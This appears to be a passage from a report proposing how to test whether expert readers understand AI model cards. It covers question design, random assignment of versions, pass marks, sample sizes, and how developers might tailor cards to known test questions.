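A test with only fact-finding questions would make a model card look easier to understand than it is. In *Data Comics for Education* (2026), the median participant got two-thirds of the fact-finding questions right but only a third of the comprehension questions.

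A suspicious reader could answer the question about missing evidence correctly by doubting everything, so the card should also contain a claim that the evidence supports. For example, the developer might claim that the released model refuses at least 95% of the harmful requests in a certain test, and report that this version refused 990 of 1,000. Readers answer the same question about both claims, and the correct answer for the supported claim is "yes".

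Readers should answer the two questions about claims and hand in their answers before they see the other questions. Otherwise, they would turn to the framework to answer the question about the lowest passing score, and they would start comparing documents because the test required it.

Two people mark each answer without knowing which version of the document the reader had. For the claim on page 3, they count a "no" only if the reader mentions the earlier version or the missing tools. If the reader objects instead that 48 is too close to 50 for a test of 100 questions, the markers should record the objection, because it identifies a real weakness, but it doesn't show that the reader found the note.

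The test needs 40 people who review AI evaluations for regulators, auditors or research groups, and 40 who know the dangerous subject but not AI testing, such as biologists for a biology task. Nobody who works for the developer takes part. The testers report the two groups separately, because a combined result could hide a bad result for one group behind a good result for the other.

A computer randomly assigns 20 people in each group to version A and 20 to version B. Nobody reads both, because a person who has seen the note in one version will look for it in the other.

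Readers have 90 minutes and may search the files and take notes. At 300 words a page, the card has about 60,000 words, which would take around four hours to read at 250 words a minute, so readers have to choose where to look, as they would before a real deadline. A separate round could let them use AI assistants.

A version passes for a group of 20 readers if at least 16 answer correctly on each of the four scored levels and on the supported claim. The testers do not average across questions, and they print the range of 58% to 92% beside any result of 16 out of 20. Confidence has no pass mark, but if readers who missed the note are as sure of their answers as those who found it, warning them to "check anything you're unsure of" won't help.

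Twenty readers per version are enough to detect a large difference. If six readers of version A notice the missing evidence and 16 readers of version B do, chance would produce a gap that big less than 1% of the time. If the numbers are 12 and 16, chance would produce a gap that big about 30% of the time. Testers would need about 80 readers per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 60% and 80%.

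The choice of pass mark can also affect which version seems better. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) compared ways of presenting a privacy policy and set the pass mark at five correct answers out of six. Two designs did best by that standard, but with a pass mark of six, the differences between designs were no longer reliable. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with between 32.4% and 78.2% of first attempts correct. The testers of Model M's card should therefore set their passing rule in advance and publish the results for each question, so that others can apply a different rule.

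Writing good questions also takes a lot of work. Of the 56 students recruited for a reading study in *Connecting the Dots* (2026), 38 took part only in pilots, which were partly for trying out versions of the quiz. A pilot of Model M's test would probably reveal some ambiguous questions, and the readers in that pilot couldn't take the real test.

### Writing to the test

A developer that knows the questions could make those five answers prominent and neglect the rest of the card. This could happen under the EU procedure, because companies write their own questions or hire someone to do it.

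Some writing to the test is harmless or even useful. If Model M's developer moves the note to page 61 because it expects a question about the note, later readers benefit. The leaflet procedure depends on companies making such changes between rounds.

A developer that knows which facts the questions will cover can describe those facts well and neglect the rest. An outside body could prevent this by choosing claims at random after the developer has finished the card, then writing new questions about them at the same five levels. Suppose a card describes 60 tests and ten of the descriptions leave out something important. If the outside body picks five tests at random, it has about a 61% chance of including at least one of the ten. The developer can't know in advance which tests the outside body will pick, so it has a reason to describe all 60 properly.

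Testers also may not know what evidence the developer left out of a real card, which makes it hard to test whether readers notice the gaps. They can instead delete a known fact, such as the version used in one test, from a copy of the card and count how many readers notice, much as the journals did with planted errors.

Even an honest pass shows only that readers understood the document, not that its scores are true.

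### Finding enough experts

Few people are qualified to review frontier AI evaluations, and they have little time. A test in which 40 of them each spent 90 minutes on an invented card would take 60 hours of expert work, not counting pilots. A developer that releases a model every few weeks couldn't run such a test for every release.

EU regulators can accept reader-test results from a similar medicine leaflet in place of a new test. HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, has a procedure for this called a bridging report, which lets a company cite one tested leaflet for content and another for design. AI developers reuse the same chapter plan from one model card to the next, so they could test the format once and then test only the parts that change.

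Having each expert test both layouts could also halve the number of experts needed. *JudgmentLens* (2026) compared a new tool for reading court judgments with ordinary PDFs by having all 16 participants use both, with the order balanced across participants. For system cards, each expert could read two invented cards, one in each layout. The second card would need a different kind of gap, because anyone who had just caught a wrong model version would check for that first. The testers would also have to balance both the order and the pairing of cards with layouts, which the bank's study had trouble with.

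Graduate students can also answer some questions without an expert, such as whether readers can find the score and say what it measures. The developer can then fix any problems the students have before using any expert's time.

A handful of expert reviewers can still reveal a serious fault. If half of all reviewers would miss the note on page 139, the chance that all five reviewers in a test find it is about 3%. So a developer that can recruit only five will almost certainly learn that the note is in the wrong place, but won't learn how many readers would miss it.
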